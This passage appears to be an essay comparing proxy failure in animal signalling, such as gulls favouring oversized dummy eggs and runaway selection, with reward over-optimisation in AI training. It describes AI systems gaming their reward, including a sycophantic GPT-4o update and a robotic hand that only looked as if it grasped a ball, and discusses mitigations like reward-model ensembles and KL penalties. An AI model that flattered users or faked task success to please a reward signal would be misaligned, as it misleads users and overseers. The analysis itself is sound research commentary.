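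The two conditions exclude the beetle's bottle, since no bottle maker gains from attracting beetles. According to a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, simple decision rules also rely on proxies but don't fail through feedback, perhaps because the parties' goals are aligned. This helps to explain why the conditions also exclude a gull's ordinary eggs, which gain nothing by misleading the gull. A cuckoo's egg benefits from misleading its host, so nests that cuckoos visit fit the theory better than nests that experimenters visit.

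Another commentary disputes that two of the examples from ecology are failures. The first is the race between newborn marsupials for their mother's teats. An observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats, and John and colleagues suggest that a weak infant that puts its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier one. The second is Fisher's runaway process, in which a preference and an ornament spread together. The commentators propose warning colours and kin recognition as better examples, and stress the role of costs.

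Whether runaway selection is a failure depends on the female's goal. Suppose 60 per cent of a long-tailed male's sons survive to breed, compared with 80 per cent of a short-tailed male's, but each surviving son of the long-tailed male fathers two young, while each surviving son of the short-tailed male fathers one. The long-tailed male's sons then produce 1.2 young for each son born, and the short-tailed male's produce 0.8. The long tail therefore misleads the female if her goal is healthy sons, but leads her to the better mate if her goal is grandchildren.

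John and colleagues largely answered the commentators in their original article. They accept Fisher's point that a peahen who prefers small tails will have unattractive sons, and they state that any claim of proxy failure applies only to a particular goal at a particular level. They count runaway signals as failures from the viewpoint of biologists who expect signals to indicate fitness. That defence works, but it weakens the example, because the usual measure of evolutionary success is descendants, not the health of sons. The same ambiguity affects AI. A user who only wants to feel good loses nothing when a chatbot flatters him, so sycophancy is a failure only if the goal is something like the user's approval on reflection.

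Fooling a receiver can even serve a person's purposes. The sweetener aspartame binds to the receptor for sweet tastes and produces about 200 times the effect of sugar. People choose it because it provides sweetness without sugar's calories. John and colleagues call this proxy appropriation. The lamps that keep mayflies over the river exploit the insects' response in a similar way, but there the insects benefit.

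The theory shows that the cases share a structure, but it can't yet predict how far a given proxy will fail. John and colleagues admit that existing mathematical models are specific to their fields and that they don't know what a general one would look like. For example, Gao and colleagues' formulas contain constants that researchers have to fit to each reward model and couldn't get from a study of peacocks.

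### How many features the search can change

Baerends's group varied the size, shape, colour and speckling of eggs. Five values for each would give 625 possible eggs. Machine searches can have far more options. A policy that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can produce 10⁴⁰⁰ different sequences, and a search over images can adjust more than 100,000 numbers at once. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that optimisation could exploit every available degree of freedom, including bugs in a simulated physics engine, blind spots in a learned model and people's willingness to help.

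A calculation shows why the number of features matters. Suppose a receiver's response weights a feature that indicates quality by 1 and each of several irrelevant features by 0.1. Suppose also that a search can move a fixed distance from an ordinary input, in whatever direction raises the response most.

| Irrelevant features | Rise in response | Rise in the useful feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
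| 10,000 | 10.05 | 0.10 |

With four irrelevant features, nearly all the change is in quality. With 10,000, the response rises ten times as much and quality barely changes, even though the receiver's error on each feature is just as small. An experimenter painting stimuli by hand would probably never find these errors, but an algorithm that adjusts all the features together finds them immediately.

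In this example the proxy becomes nearly useless but not harmful. Harm can follow when features compete for limited resources. Neth discusses a theorem that, if increasing any feature uses some of a limited resource, maximising a proxy drives every relevant feature it omits to its lowest possible value. A university department that counts publications may stop caring about originality and submit many versions of the same paper to journals. Similarly, when a policy's answers must be short, reassuring phrases leave less space for facts. The damage depends partly on how low the omitted features can fall.

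### Who corrects the receiver, and how fast

Among frogs, a new call and the females' response to it both change over generations, so each has time to affect the other. Mayflies have had only decades to adapt to electric lights. When a policy is trained against a reward model in the ordinary way, the reward model is the receiver, and it stays fixed while the policy is updated hundreds or thousands of times.

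A developer can retrain a reward model far faster than evolution can alter a gull. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model while the policy is being trained. The method feeds the reward model information from the policy's internal activity, so that the reward model changes during training instead of remaining a fixed pattern that the policy can exploit. Gulls learn too, but sitting on an odd dummy egg tended to make them prefer that kind.

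Natural selection has an advantage over a developer because it acts directly on the goal. A gull that neglects its eggs for something else leaves fewer chicks, whatever the reason for its mistake. A developer usually corrects a reward model with more human judgements, which are another proxy for the goal. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose an output that only appears to match what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

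John and colleagues argue that selection acting on the regulator limits how far its proxy can drift. For example, a company whose sales targets stop tracking profit may go bankrupt. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a similar check on a reward signal, though it took days rather than generations. The check worked because people could see the flattery, and it would have been much weaker against a fault that users liked and experts couldn't detect.

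### Fear of large eggs and penalties for strange answers

Factors other than the response can also stop an input from becoming too extreme. In widowbirds, for example, the burden of carrying a long tail may limit its length. A policy receives no penalty for a bizarre answer unless the developer adds one.

Training can include a penalty for disagreement among reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation. The penalty is a little like the fear that Baerends's group thought was holding gulls back from the largest dummies, in that each is a separate influence opposing a response that would otherwise keep rising. The comparison is speculative because the gulls' fear is uncertain.

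If the gulls really were afraid, their fear is closer to a KL penalty than to a penalty for disagreement among reward models. A gull seems to avoid objects that are too large and strange, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to familiar answers. Nothing suggests that it consults several judgements of an egg and hesitates when they conflict. Fear would make a gull settle for a smaller dummy without making it any better at telling a dummy from an egg, just as a KL penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate.
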